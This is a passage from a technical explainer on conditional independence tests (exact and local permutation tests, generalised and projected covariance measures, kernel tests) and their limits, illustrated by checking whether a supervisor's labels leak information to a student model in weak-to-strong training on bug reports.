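| Badges on older-style reports after shuffling, on average | 80 | 20 |
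| Badges on older-style reports in the data | 40 | 60 |

Across shuffles, the number of badges that land on the older style has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so both groups are more than eleven standard deviations from the average. Dividing by the square of the group size lowers the two levels to one in 10 million and one in 20 million, but the test still easily raises an alarm.

The gaps in the two groups have opposite signs. Over all 1,000 reports, exactly half of those in each style carry a badge, so a test that ignored the true answer would find no link between style and badge. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test would find no link either, because it adds the signed gaps from all the groups, and here −40 and +40 cancel. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017) lists this test among the classical ones for such data and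 notes that it needs strong assumptions. Testing each group separately, or adding squared gaps, avoids the cancellation.

The student's view can be arbitrarily complicated, since only the values of $Z$ have to repeat across reports. For example, the team could train a classifier on one set of reports to guess the badge from the code, trace and true answer, and use its accuracy on a second set as the measure of dependence. The team would then repeatedly shuffle the badges among reports in the second set that have the same true answer, and count how often the accuracy is at least as high as before. A poor classifier would reduce the test's power but wouldn't cause extra false alarms.

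### What else to hold fixed

The argument that a student can learn from a misled supervisor requires independence given the true answer alone. Adding other variables to $Z$ changes what counts as a leak. In the leaky project, the badge depends on the code only through its style, so if the team holds both the true answer and style fixed, there is no leak by definition, and the test will raise an alarm no more often than its significance level allows. But the student still gets every report in the older style wrong, because 60% of the labels there are wrong. Independence given the true answer and style only makes the errors look like noise within each style. The team would need to know separately that the majority label is right in each style.

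Holding another variable fixed can also create dependence. Suppose that long traces and reporters' badges are unrelated among real reports, and that the maintainers send a report to a specialist if it has a long trace or its reporter has a badge. Among the real reports sent to a specialist, every report from someone without a badge has a long trace, but many from people with a badge don't. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, call this pattern a v-structure, in which two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is fixed.

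There are still good reasons to hold more than the true answer fixed. If an alarm disappears once the team also accounts for how difficult each bug is to diagnose, the information probably leaks through difficulty, which tells the team what to remove from the student's view. But difficulty is usually a continuous score, so when the team conditions on both difficulty and the yes-or-no truth, the combined values never repeat exactly. The same problem arises if the truth is continuous, such as the probability that someone will exploit the bug or the cost of fixing it.

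### When a discrete variable hardly ever repeats

Many useful conditioning variables lie between a yes-or-no answer and a continuous score. For instance, the team might hold fixed which of several hundred code repositories a report concerns. Canonne and colleagues worked out how the required sample grows with the number of values, $k$. They considered two-valued $V$ and $E$, and asked for a test that is right at least two thirds of the time, both when there is no leak and when the distribution is at least a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ from every leak-free one. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples that is both necessary and sufficient is

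$$\max\left(\frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}},\ \min\left(\frac{k^{7/8}}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{k^{6/7}}{\varepsilon^{8/7}}\right)\right).$$

For a leak of size 0.1, a thousand values require roughly 30 times as many examples as two values, and a million values roughly 12,600 times as many. The test estimates the squared gap between the actual shares and those expected under independence. An unbiased estimate of it needs at least four examples with the same value of $Z$, so any value with fewer examples contributes nothing.

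Text is an extreme case. It is discrete, since there are only so many strings of a given length, but two people rarely write the same paragraph. Text can enter $Z$ because the true answer is itself a text, such as the correct explanation of a bug, or because the team wants to hold the reporter's description fixed. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that the difficulty depends on how often values repeat, not on whether $Z$ is continuous. Write $\rho_J$ for the probability that $J$ independent draws of $Z$ are all different. If a test of $n$ examples has level $\alpha$ for all leak-free distributions with a discrete $Z$, then for every leak and every $J \ge n(n-1)$,

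$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha\,\rho_J + (1-\rho_J) + \frac{n(n-1)}{J}.$$

The proof is simpler than Shah and Peters's. Imagine a database of $J$ reports from a leaky project, each with a different text.

1. Draw $n$ different reports from the database at random. They have the same distribution as a fresh sample from the leaky project.
2. Now draw $n$ reports again, but put each one back before drawing the next. This is a sample from a project with no leak, because the text identifies a single report in the database, and so determines both its code and its badge.
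3. The two ways of drawing give the same results unless the second picks some report twice, which is very unlikely if the database is large enough. A test that rarely raises an alarm on the second kind of sample therefore rarely does so on the first.

Suppose each text consists of six words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, which gives $10^{24}$ equally likely texts. With 5,000 reports and $J$ set to 25 billion, the bound implies that a test at the 5% level has less than a 5.2% chance of detecting any leak. Real descriptions aren't random strings, and stock phrases recur, but most groups would still contain only one report, leaving nothing to shuffle.

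This doesn't contradict Sutherland's result for discrete variables. Every text with a positive probability eventually recurs, but for most texts this would take far more reports than anyone will ever collect.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation where the leak was as strong as possible, because $V$ and $E$ were the same coin toss. $Z$ was equally likely to take each of its possible values, and the number of values ranged from 10 to 120. At every sample size they tried, the permutation test's power dropped quickly as the number of values grew.

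### Bins and pairs

When $Z$ is continuous, the usual compromise is to group examples with similar values. In a local permutation test, the team divides the severity scale into bins and measures the dependence between code and badge within them. It then makes copies of the data with the badges shuffled within each bin, and compares the dependence in the original data with the dependence in the copies. The shuffle is no longer exact, because reports in the same bin differ slightly in severity.

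Suppose a project has no leak, but the share of reports in the older style and the share with a badge both rise steadily from 25% at severity 0 to 75% at severity 10. If one bin covers the whole scale, style and badge have a correlation of about 0.08, only because both rise with severity. The expected z-score (the number of standard deviations from zero) is 1.9 with 500 reports and 5.9 with 5,000, so more data makes a false alarm more likely. With ten bins, the expected z-score for 5,000 reports falls to about 0.06, and reaching 2 would take nearly five million reports.

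The bins must therefore narrow as the sample grows, but not so much that they are nearly empty. Kim and colleagues show that about $n^{2/5}$ bins give the best possible power, up to a constant factor, if the distribution of $V$ and $E$ changes at a limited rate as $Z$ changes. For 5,000 reports this means 31 bins with about 160 reports each. Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate with this many bins requires somewhat more smoothness than that. They reduce this requirement by using two sets of bins, a finer one for shuffling and a coarser one for measuring dependence. They also prove that if the bins are too wide for the sample size, some smooth, leak-free distributions will set off the test almost every time.

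Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the team choose the bins after seeing the severities, as long as it hasn't looked at the code or the badges. The team can sort the reports by severity, pair each one with its neighbor, and decide whether to swap the two badges by tossing a coin. This avoids empty bins altogether. Chen and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

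$$4 \sum_k (m_k - 1)\, a_k\, b_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the number of reports in bin $k$, $a_k$ is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of $V$ at any two severities in the bin, and $b_k$ is the same for $E$. In the project with steadily rising shares, neighbors among 5,000 reports are 0.002 points apart on average. If $V$ is just the coding style, the excess with 2,500 pairs is about 0.02 percentage points. Because the formula multiplies $a_k$ by $b_k$, slow change in one variable partly makes up for faster change in the other.

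Using pairs reduces power by a limited amount. Chen and colleagues compare pairs with the best test available to someone who knows the exact distributions of $V$ and $E$ at each severity. Under smoothness and some technical conditions, there is a test on pairs whose signal-to-noise ratio is at least a quarter of the best test's. Since this ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, the team would need at most about 16 times as many reports for the same power. In a model where normally distributed noise and a shared hidden cause drive $V$ and $E$, using bins of size $m$ multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$ when leaks are weak, or about 0.71 for pairs. If the best test in this model has 80% power at the 5% level, a test on pairs has about 55% and one on bins of ten about 76%.

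The guarantee of one quarter relies on a measure of dependence that uses the true distributions, which the team doesn't know. Swapping the badges in a pair reverses the direction of the relationship but leaves its strength unchanged, so the team needs some idea of the direction before it can test pairs. In the leaky project, older-style reports have fewer badges if they are real and more if they are false. A team that expected the same direction for real and false reports would miss the leak, however many pairs it had.

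Pairing also needs a smoothness assumption. Chen and colleagues show that for any distribution with suitable densities and a one-dimensional $Z$, the average product of the two distances between neighbors goes to zero as the sample grows. But this can happen arbitrarily slowly, so without a limit on the rate of change, the team doesn't know whether 5,000 reports are enough.

### How much data a smaller leak requires

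Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, measure how hard it is to detect a leak by the critical radius. This is the smallest total variation distance from the leak-free distributions at which some test can keep the sum of its worst false-alarm rate and worst missed-leak rate to at most one third. They take $Z$ to be a single number in a bounded range and assume that the distributions of $V$ and $E$ change at a limited rate as $Z$ changes. If $V$ and $E$ each have a fixed number of categories, the critical radius with $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$, and no test can do better.

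If $V$ and $E$ are continuous too, the rate is $n^{-2s/(5s+2)}$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of their joint density at each value of $Z$. When $s = 1$, the density changes at a limited rate. The table below converts the rates into sample sizes. Its first row comes from Canonne and colleagues' formula for a $Z$ with two values.

| True answer | Student's view and cues | Extra data to detect a leak half as large | Extra data to detect a leak a tenth as large |
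|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Categories | 4 times | 100 times |
| One continuous number | Categories | 5.7 times | 320 times |
| One continuous number | Continuous, $s = 1$ | 11 times | 3,200 times |

These are only rates, and the number of reports the team needs also depends on constants that the theorems don't specify. Moving from a yes-or-no answer to a severity score requires fairly few additional reports if the smoothness assumption holds and severity is the only continuous variable in $Z$.

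Each additional variable in $Z$ makes similar reports much harder to find. If the team cuts every variable into ten slices, 5,000 reports give an average of 500 per bin for one variable, 50 for two, five for three and 0.5 for four. Pairing avoids the empty bins, but the nearest partner is no longer very similar. With ten variables spread evenly over their ranges, a box has to cover about 43% of each range to contain one report on average. The problem is usually worse for an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, because it can have several hundred dimensions. With 768 evenly spread dimensions, the box would have to cover about 99% of each range. Real embeddings are less spread out, but the team would still have to show that neighboring texts have similar distributions of code and badges.

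Neykov and colleagues point out that $n^{-2/5}$ is also the known rate for testing whether data follow a given smooth distribution in one dimension. In $d$ dimensions, that rate is $n^{-2/(4+d)}$ at the same smoothness. If leak tests follow the same pattern, halving the detectable leak with ten variables in $Z$ would take 128 times as much data. Averin and colleagues also discuss how conditional independence tests lose power as more variables are held fixed. They list as an open challenge testing a mix of categorical and continuous variables without binning the continuous ones.

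### Where the true answers come from

Even the exact test for a yes-or-no truth needs clean labels, meaning reports whose true answer is known. This is awkward for weak-to-strong training, which is meant for tasks where reliable answers are scarce. The team might pay experts to investigate a random sample, wait for later events to settle the question, or plant bugs of its own. But planted bugs don't come with real reporters, so the team can't use them to learn who has a badge.

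Detecting a small leak can require many clean labels. Suppose a fifth of real reports are in the older style, and 70% of those carry a badge, compared with 80% of other real reports. To detect this difference with 80% power at a 2.5% significance level, the team needs about 1,200 real reports with known answers. It also needs a separate set of false reports to test for a leak among those.

An easier option is to use a stand-in for the truth, such as a second reviewer's opinion. But even an accurate stand-in can cause false alarms. Suppose half of all reports are real, and let $V$ be whether the trace shows a genuine crash. $V$ and the badge each match the truth 80% of the time and are independent given the truth, so there is no leak. The stand-in is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the trace and the badge given the truth.

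Of 500 reports that the stand-in marks "real", about 450 are real and 50 are not. The 50 false ones usually have neither a genuine crash nor a badge, which makes the two go together. In this group,

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \Pr(\text{badge}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74,$$

$$\Pr(\text{crash and badge}) = 0.9 \times 0.8^2 + 0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.58.$$

Under independence, the second probability would be $0.74^2 = 0.5476$. The covariance is therefore 0.0324, and dividing it by the variance, $0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.1924$, gives a correlation of about 0.168. With 500 reports, the expected z-score is $0.168 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 3.8$, and a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 96% of the time. The permutation test correctly detects that crash and badge are dependent given the stand-in, but the team wanted to know whether they are dependent given the truth.

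| Accuracy of the stand-in | Correlation without a leak | Expected z-score with 500 reports | Reports needed for an expected z-score of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 8,100 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 2.2 | 410 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 3.8 | 135 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 5.9 | 55 |

Collecting more reports makes the false alarm more likely, as it does with bins that are too wide. Neykov and colleagues trace the error in Györfi and Walk's 2012 proof to a similar oversight. Györfi and Walk assumed that variables that are independent at each value of $Z$ stay independent after averaging over several values, which isn't true in general.

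A stand-in for the true answer can also hide a leak. The easiest one to get is the reviewer's own verdict, which is right 80% of the time. But the reviewer decides entirely by the badge, so every report marked "real" has one and every report marked "not real" lacks one. Shuffling badges among reports with the same verdict therefore changes nothing, and the test would never detect a leak, even on the leaky project.

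The team could restrict the test to reports whose true answer is obvious, but the leak might only affect the difficult ones. It could also have experts check a few hundred reports, estimate how often the stand-in is wrong, and calculate how much correlation to expect without a leak. But the calculation above assumes that, among reports with the same true answer, the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the trace and the badge. This is another conditional independence claim, and checking it also requires clean labels.

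## How do regression-based tests work, and when can they be trusted?

Instead of sorting reports into bins of similar severity, a team can use the generalised covariance measure, the test that Shah and Peters ran on the waves. It regresses the code and the badge separately on severity, then checks whether the residuals are correlated. The team has to assume that both regressions predict well. Shah and Peters argue that choosing a regression method for a given problem is a more familiar task than guessing the shape of a whole joint distribution.

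### Multiplying the residuals

Let $V$ and $E$ each be a single number. For example, $V$ is 1 for the older coding style and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is 1 for a badge and 0 for none. The test has five steps:

1. Predict $V$ from $Z$ with any regression method, which gives a prediction $\hat f(z_i)$ for each report $i$.
2. Predict $E$ from $Z$ in the same way, which gives $\hat g(z_i)$.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each report: $R_i = (v_i - \hat f(z_i))(e_i - \hat g(z_i))$.
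4. Multiply the mean of these products by $\sqrt n$ and divide by their standard deviation:

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}.$$

5. For a level of 5%, raise an alarm if $T$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the leak-free project where the shares of older-style reports and of reports with badges both rise steadily with severity, both shares are 57% at severity 6.4. An older-style report with a badge has two residuals of 0.43, whose product is about 0.18. The product is about 0.32 for a report with neither feature and about −0.25 for a report with just one. When style and badge are independent at this severity, these three kinds make up 32%, 18% and 49% of reports, respectively, and the products average zero. If badges were more common in the older style, more of the products would be positive and their average would be above zero.

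Fitting a straight line to each share removes the false alarms that wide bins cause on this project, because the shares follow straight lines.

### Why the test tolerates some regression error

Real regressions are never exactly right. To see how much error the test can absorb, write $V = f(Z) + \varepsilon$ and $E = g(Z) + \xi$, where $f$ and $g$ are the true conditional means and the noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ average zero at every severity. Each residual is then noise plus regression error, and multiplying two of them gives four terms:

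$$\sqrt n\,\bar R=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i\Big[\varepsilon_i\xi_i+\varepsilon_i\,(g-\hat g)(z_i)+\xi_i\,(f-\hat f)(z_i)+(f-\hat f)(z_i)\,(g-\hat g)(z_i)\Big].$$

The products $\varepsilon_i\xi_i$ have mean zero if there is no leak. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum is close to normal in large samples, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it close to standard normal. This step needs the moment conditions, which keep the variance of $\varepsilon\xi$ above some positive number and a moment slightly higher than the second below some limit. A badge meets the upper limit because it is either 0 or 1, but it can violate the lower one if almost everyone has a badge.

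The two middle terms multiply the noise in one variable by the regression error in the other. Without a leak, $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given every severity and every badge. Since $\hat g$ depends only on severities and badges, the sum of $\varepsilon_i(g-\hat g)(z_i)$ also has mean zero. Its variance is the mean squared error of $\hat g$, with each squared error weighted by the variance of $\varepsilon$ at that severity. The variance goes to zero as long as the regression error does, however slowly. The same argument applies to the other middle term.

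The last term contains no noise that could average out. Let $A_f$ and $A_g$ be the mean squared regression errors of $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ over the sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most $\sqrt{n A_f A_g}$ in size, so it vanishes if $A_f A_g$ shrinks faster than $1/n$. Shah and Peters prove that if all these conditions hold uniformly over a set of null distributions, $T$ converges uniformly to the standard normal distribution, and the test has uniform level over that set.

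Only the product matters, so it is enough if both mean squared errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 reports. A crude regression for the code can be acceptable if the regression for the badge is very accurate. If severity is the only variable in $Z$ and both means change at a limited rate as severity changes, good regressions have a mean squared error proportional to $n^{-2/3}$, which is fast enough. But the bound on the last term shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many reports.

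The requirement becomes harder to meet as $Z$ includes more variables. For general smooth functions of $d$ variables, Shah and Peters's condition implies that at least one of the two means must have roughly $d/2$ derivatives, which is about five when there are ten variables. The means can be less smooth if their structure is simpler, for example if they depend linearly on only a few of the variables.

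### When more data makes false alarms more likely

Suppose $V$ is the length of the crash trace and the cue is the reporter's reputation score, both scaled so that their noise has a variance of about 1. The project pays a bounty for bugs of severity 7 or more, which attracts experienced reporters who attach long traces. Mean trace length and mean reputation therefore both jump at severity 7. Length and reputation are unrelated among reports of the same severity, so there is no leak. But both regressions smooth over the jump and miss the same component, each with a mean squared error of 0.05.

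The last term in the expansion is then $0.05\sqrt n$. Since the residual products have a standard deviation close to 1, the distribution of $T$ shifts by about this amount.

| Reports | Shift in $T$ | False-alarm rate | Shared error that would keep the rate near 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 | 17% | 0.010 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 71% | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 99.9% | 0.002 |

More data helps only if the regressions improve quickly enough. A regression method that can't represent a jump will keep missing it, and the false-alarm rate will approach 100%. *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) reports a similar problem in a simulation where $Z$ had ten variables whose effects did not simply add up. When the regression method assumed that they did, the tests gave too many false alarms. In settings where the assumption was correct, no false-alarm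 rate was significantly above 5% with 400 observations.

The team can't measure the regression error directly from its results. When it checks the regressions on new reports, the mean squared prediction error is about 1.05, but nobody knows that a perfect regression would have achieved 1.00. Trying several methods helps a little, because if a second method brings the prediction error down to 1.01, the first must have missed at least 0.04. But if no method does better than 1.05, they may all be missing the same thing.

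The statistic can't distinguish this error from a real leak either, because a leak with an average covariance of 0.05 would shift $T$ by the same amount. Regression errors that shift $T$ in the opposite direction could even cancel such a leak. The condition on $A_f A_g$ guards against the worst case, though. If the two regressions miss unrelated components, the products of their errors average out and $T$ hardly shifts.

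Shah and Peters concede that selecting a good regression method is "mathematically an equally impossible problem" and rely on knowledge of the subject to guide the choice. For example, a team that knows about the bounty can let both regressions jump at 7. Shah and Peters also advise against fitting the regressions on one part of the data and computing $T$ on another, because a regression's errors are usually larger at severities it wasn't fitted to.

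### Why independence of the residuals is the wrong thing to test

Uncorrelated residuals can still be dependent, so a stronger test checks whether they are fully independent. This test is valid in an additive noise model, where the noise in $V$ and $E$ has the same distribution at every value of $Z$. *Semiparametric Efficiency of Residual Correlation Testing under Gaussian Additive Noise Models* (2026) explains that testing conditional independence in such a model reduces to testing whether the two noise terms are independent.

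Shah and Peters give an example that breaks this assumption. Let $Z$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and set

$$V = Z \cdot N_1, \qquad E = Z \cdot N_2.$$

Once $Z$ is fixed, only $N_1$ and $N_2$ vary, so there is no leak. Both conditional means are zero, so a perfect regression leaves $V$ and $E$ unchanged as residuals. These residuals are uncorrelated, but both tend to be large in magnitude when $Z$ is far from zero and small when it is near zero, so their squares have a correlation of 0.25. A test that can detect this correlation will almost always raise a false alarm on a large sample, even though the regressions made no error.

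The classical test of partial correlation also fails here, although it only tests for correlation. It divides the average product of the two residuals by the product of their standard deviations, which is 1, but the products of the residuals have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 3$. The statistic therefore varies more than the test assumes, and the test raises false alarms about 26% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The generalised covariance measure avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the products.

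Yes-or-no variables usually violate the additive noise assumption too. In the project with steadily rising shares, the residual of a badge at severity 6.4 is either 0.43 or −0.57. Someone can work out the severity from either this residual or the one for coding style, so the two residuals are dependent even without a leak.

Shah and Peters compared their test with three others on five null distributions, using 100 simulated data sets at each of five sample sizes from 50 to 400. The other three were a kernel test of conditional independence, a test based on predicting residuals, and a version of their own test that checked the residuals for full independence. Two of the distributions used the fading wave from their earlier simulation at low frequencies ($a = 2$ and $a = 4$). In the third, $Z$ had two components, and in the fourth, $V$ and $E$ each had two. In the fifth, only the spread of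 $V$ and $E$ depended on $Z$, as in the example above.

The generalised covariance measure kept its level once the sample was large enough to estimate the conditional means, but the version with full independence did not. With only 100 data sets, an observed false-alarm rate had to reach about 11% to count as evidence against a true rate of 5%, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a moderate excess. Adding $0.2V$ to $E$ created a leak that every test except the one based on predicting residuals could detect, particularly in larger samples. However, this leak was linear, which is the kind a covariance detects best.

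### Views with many dimensions

If $V$ has $d_V$ coordinates and $E$ has $d_E$, Shah and Peters compute a statistic $T_{jk}$ for every pair of coordinates and take the largest in absolute value:

$$S = \max_{j,k} |T_{jk}|.$$

To set its threshold, the test estimates the correlations between the residual products of different pairs, simulates normal variables with those correlations, and records the largest absolute value in each simulation. For a 5% level, the threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima. The test uses the maximum rather than a sum of squares because regression errors build up in a sum, while the bias in the maximum is no larger than the largest bias of any single pair.

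This makes it possible to test text. An embedding model can turn the code and trace into, say, 768 numbers, which become the coordinates of $V$. If the text carries no leak, neither does any fixed function of it, so the embedding doesn't cause false alarms by itself. But the embedding has to be fixed in advance. The guarantee no longer applies if the team tunes the embedding model to predict badges and then runs the test on the same reports.

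The team also has to assume that a regression can predict each of the 768 coordinates from $Z$ accurately enough. The proof requires slightly smaller regression errors as the number of coordinates grows, and its result is for large samples. One of its conditions limits the seventh power of $\log(d_V d_E n)$ relative to $n$. For 768 coordinates, one badge and 5,000 reports, that power is about 184 million, far larger than $n$. The threshold may still be accurate at this sample size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

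Testing more coordinates reduces the test's power. With one coordinate, the test detects a leak that shifts $T$ by 3 85% of the time. If the team tests 768 unrelated coordinates, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 4, and the chance that the same leak in one coordinate pushes that coordinate's $T$ past the threshold falls to about 16%. The threshold can be lower if the coordinates are correlated.

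Finding no dependence in the embedding is weaker evidence about the text, because the embedding may discard details, such as indentation, that identify the reporter and that a student could still use. The maximum also considers coordinates one at a time. Suppose two coordinates are each positive half the time, independently of each other, and badges are common when their signs agree and rare when they differ. Neither coordinate alone is correlated with the badge, so the test misses this leak at any sample size.

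### Leaks that cancel

The generalised covariance measure estimates the covariance of $V$ and $E$ at each severity, averaged over severities. Leaks of opposite sign at different severities can therefore cancel, as they do in the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. Suppose half of all bugs are minor and half are serious, and half of each group is in the older coding style.

| | Badges in the older style | Badges in other code | Covariance of style and badge |
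|---|---|---|---|
| Minor bugs | 70% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Serious bugs | 30% | 70% | −0.10 |

The average covariance is zero, so the test raises an alarm about 5% of the time, no matter how many reports the team collects. A student can still learn from this leak. If the reviewer again scores badge-holders one point too high and everyone else one point too low, and the trace shows whether a bug is minor or serious, the student will rate minor older-style bugs 0.4 points too high and serious ones 0.4 points too low.

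Scheidegger and colleagues multiply each residual product by a weight $w(Z)$ before averaging. Without a leak, the weighted average is still zero. With a weight of +1 for minor bugs and −1 for serious ones, the two covariances in the table add up instead of cancelling, and $T$ has an expected value of 4.4 with just 100 reports. A suitable weight exists whenever the covariance is nonzero over a set of severities that has positive probability. If $V$ and $E$ are both yes-or-no variables, every possible leak meets this condition.

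The team doesn't know the right weight in advance, and Scheidegger and colleagues offer two ways to find one. The first splits the sample, estimates the sign of the covariance at each severity on one part (30% of the data in their experiments), and uses these signs as weights on the rest. The parts have to be separate because otherwise the weights could copy the sign of each residual product, and $T$ would always be positive.

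The second method tries several fixed weights and takes the maximum. When $Z$ is a single number, it uses a constant weight and seven weights that switch from −1 to +1 at different cut points. Moving a cut point slightly changes the weighted average in proportion to the covariance at that severity, so if the average were zero for every possible cut point, the covariance would have to be zero everywhere. With only seven cut points, the method can still miss a covariance that changes sign many times.

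Both methods lose power against leaks that the original test already detects well. For example, if the original test has 80% power, applying a threshold corrected for eight weights reduces its power to about 53%. Because the eight statistics are correlated, the actual threshold is somewhat lower and the loss somewhat smaller.

Scheidegger and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. On a data set of Boston house prices, the original test identified five relevant variables and the two weighted tests each identified three. On data from simulated wave farms, the variables were 32 coordinates giving the generators' positions, and the researchers expected by symmetry that either all or none would affect the power output. The original test identified none, the test with estimated weights identified 11, and the test with fixed weights identified all 32.

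He and colleagues show that both the original and the weighted measure are nearly special cases of a kernel test.

### Letting a model search for the leak

No choice of weight helps if the covariance is zero at every severity. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example $E = V^2 + \text{noise}$, where $V$ is standard normal and $Z$ is irrelevant. Large positive and negative values of $V$ both raise $E$, so the covariance is zero. Something similar would happen if badges were common among reports with very short or very long traces and rare in between.

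They therefore test conditional mean independence, which holds if $V$ doesn't improve the best prediction of $E$ once $Z$ is known:

$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid V, Z] = \mathbb{E}[E \mid Z].$$

For a yes-or-no badge, conditional mean independence is the same as conditional independence, because the mean determines the whole distribution. In general it is weaker, but it is still impossible to test without assumptions, because Shah and Peters's theorem also applies to it.

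Their test, the projected covariance measure, uses a model to find the aspect of $V$ that best predicts $E$:

1. On one half of the reports, train a model to predict the badge from the code, trace and severity. Subtract what severity alone would predict, and divide by the estimated variance of the badge for reports of that kind. The result is a score for how strongly the code and trace point towards a badge.
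2. On the other half, use this score in place of $V$ and compute $T$ as before.
3. Raise an alarm only if $T$ is large and positive, above 1.64 for a level of 5%, because a useful score should be positively correlated with the badge.

When there is no leak, the code doesn't help predict the badge, so the score shrinks towards zero as the model improves, and the numerator and denominator of $T$ both approach zero. Lundborg and colleagues prove that $T$ still approaches a standard normal distribution under suitable conditions. In a linear model, for instance, the score is proportional to a small estimated coefficient, which cancels from the numerator and denominator except for its sign. The sign comes from the other half of the data.

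The main condition is similar to the original test's. The product of the two mean squared regression errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, but the error in predicting the score from severity is now measured relative to the score's variance, which may be tiny. A poor score doesn't cause false alarms, provided the regressions in the second step are accurate. To detect a leak, the score only needs to be positively correlated with the true effect of the code and trace.

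Lundborg and colleagues measure the size of a leak by $\tau$, the average squared difference between the predictions with and without $V$. In the original leaky project, the badge shares for real reports are 40% in the older style, 90% elsewhere and 80% overall, so $\tau$ is $0.2 \times 0.4^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$. In a simple linear model, their test can detect values of $\tau$ as small as order $1/n$. An earlier approach, which compares the prediction errors of two models on separate samples, can detect only values of order $1/\sqrt n$ or larger. For 10,000 reports, these limits are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

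This test has less power because it uses half the reports to find the score. If $V$ is a single number and the leak is linear, it has about 63% power where the generalised covariance measure would have 80%, even if the model finds the perfect score. The full procedure also needs five regressions, and a different random split can change the verdict, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging $T$ over many splits. They keep the threshold of 1.64 in their simulations and expect it to be conservative, but their general guarantee requires about 2.06.

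If the cue is a reputation score instead of a badge, the test can miss leaks that leave the mean unchanged. Suppose scores average 0.6 in every coding style but vary more in the older one. If the reviewer's error is proportional to the score, the extra variation does no harm to a student that minimises squared error, because the mean error is the same for every style. But if the reviewer trusts only people with scores above 0.9, older-style reports will pass more often. A team that knows the cutoff can instead test whether the score is above 0.9.

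*GFCM* (2026) automates part of this idea. It extends the generalised covariance measure to a set of features, which by default includes whether a variable falls below its 10%, 50% or 90% quantile given $Z$. These quantile features can reveal changes in the tails of a distribution even when its mean and variance stay the same. The choice of features affects the test's power but not its level, and any fixed set provably misses some leaks.

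### Testing with a single regression

A test of conditional mean independence doesn't have to split the data. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*, predict only the cue from $Z$, using a sum of simple functions whose number can grow with the sample. They then check whether the residual $\xi$ has any relationship with $W = (V, Z)$, using the quantity

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\xi\,\xi'\,\lVert W - W'\rVert\,\big],$$

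where $(\xi, W)$ and $(\xi', W')$ come from two independently drawn reports. If similar reports tend to have residuals of the same sign, the products are positive mainly for pairs that are close together and negative for pairs that are far apart, which makes the quantity positive. It is zero exactly when $V$ doesn't improve the prediction of the cue.

This approach uses every report for the test, needs no trained score, and gives a verdict that doesn't depend on a random split. The statistic's null distribution varies between data sets, so Lee and Zhang approximate it with a wild bootstrap, which repeatedly multiplies the residuals by random numbers and recomputes the statistic.

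Lee and Zhang's theory assumes that the noise in the cue is independent of $V$ and $Z$. A badge violates this assumption whenever the share of reporters who have one changes with severity. For example, the badge's variance is 0.19 where 25% of reporters have one and 0.25 where half do. Lee and Zhang acknowledge that an older test of the same general type allows the variance to change.

Using one regression also removes a safeguard. In the bounty example, the generalised covariance measure raised false alarms because both regressions missed the same jump. If only reputation had jumped at 7, the error in the trace-length regression would have been unrelated to the missed jump, and $T$ would have stayed close to its correct distribution. With Lee and Zhang's statistic, a jump that the regression misses stays in the residual, which then varies with severity. Since severity is part of $W$, the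 statistic detects this variation even if the code and trace have nothing to do with reputation. Their guarantee therefore depends on whether the one regression is flexible enough to capture the jump.

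## How do kernel tests work, and why do they raise false alarms?

The generalised covariance measure misses any leak that doesn't produce a covariance, and the projected covariance measure has to train a model to find such a leak. Kernel tests compare very many features of the code with very many features of the cue at once. The best known is the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which Kun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2011. It can detect every kind of leak, given enough data and accurate regressions. In practice it has a reputation for false alarms, which He and colleagues trace to the regressions.

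### Comparing reports in pairs

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. With a width of one severity point, severities 6 and 7 have a similarity of 0.61, and severities 6 and 9 have a similarity of 0.01. For text, a team can apply the same formula to the distance between two embeddings.

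Each such kernel is also a shortcut for comparing two lists of features. For example, $(1 + vv')^2$ is the result of listing the features $1$, $\sqrt2\,v$ and $v^2$ for $v$ and the same features for $v'$, multiplying matching features and adding the products. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list, and combinations of its features can approximate any function with finite variance.

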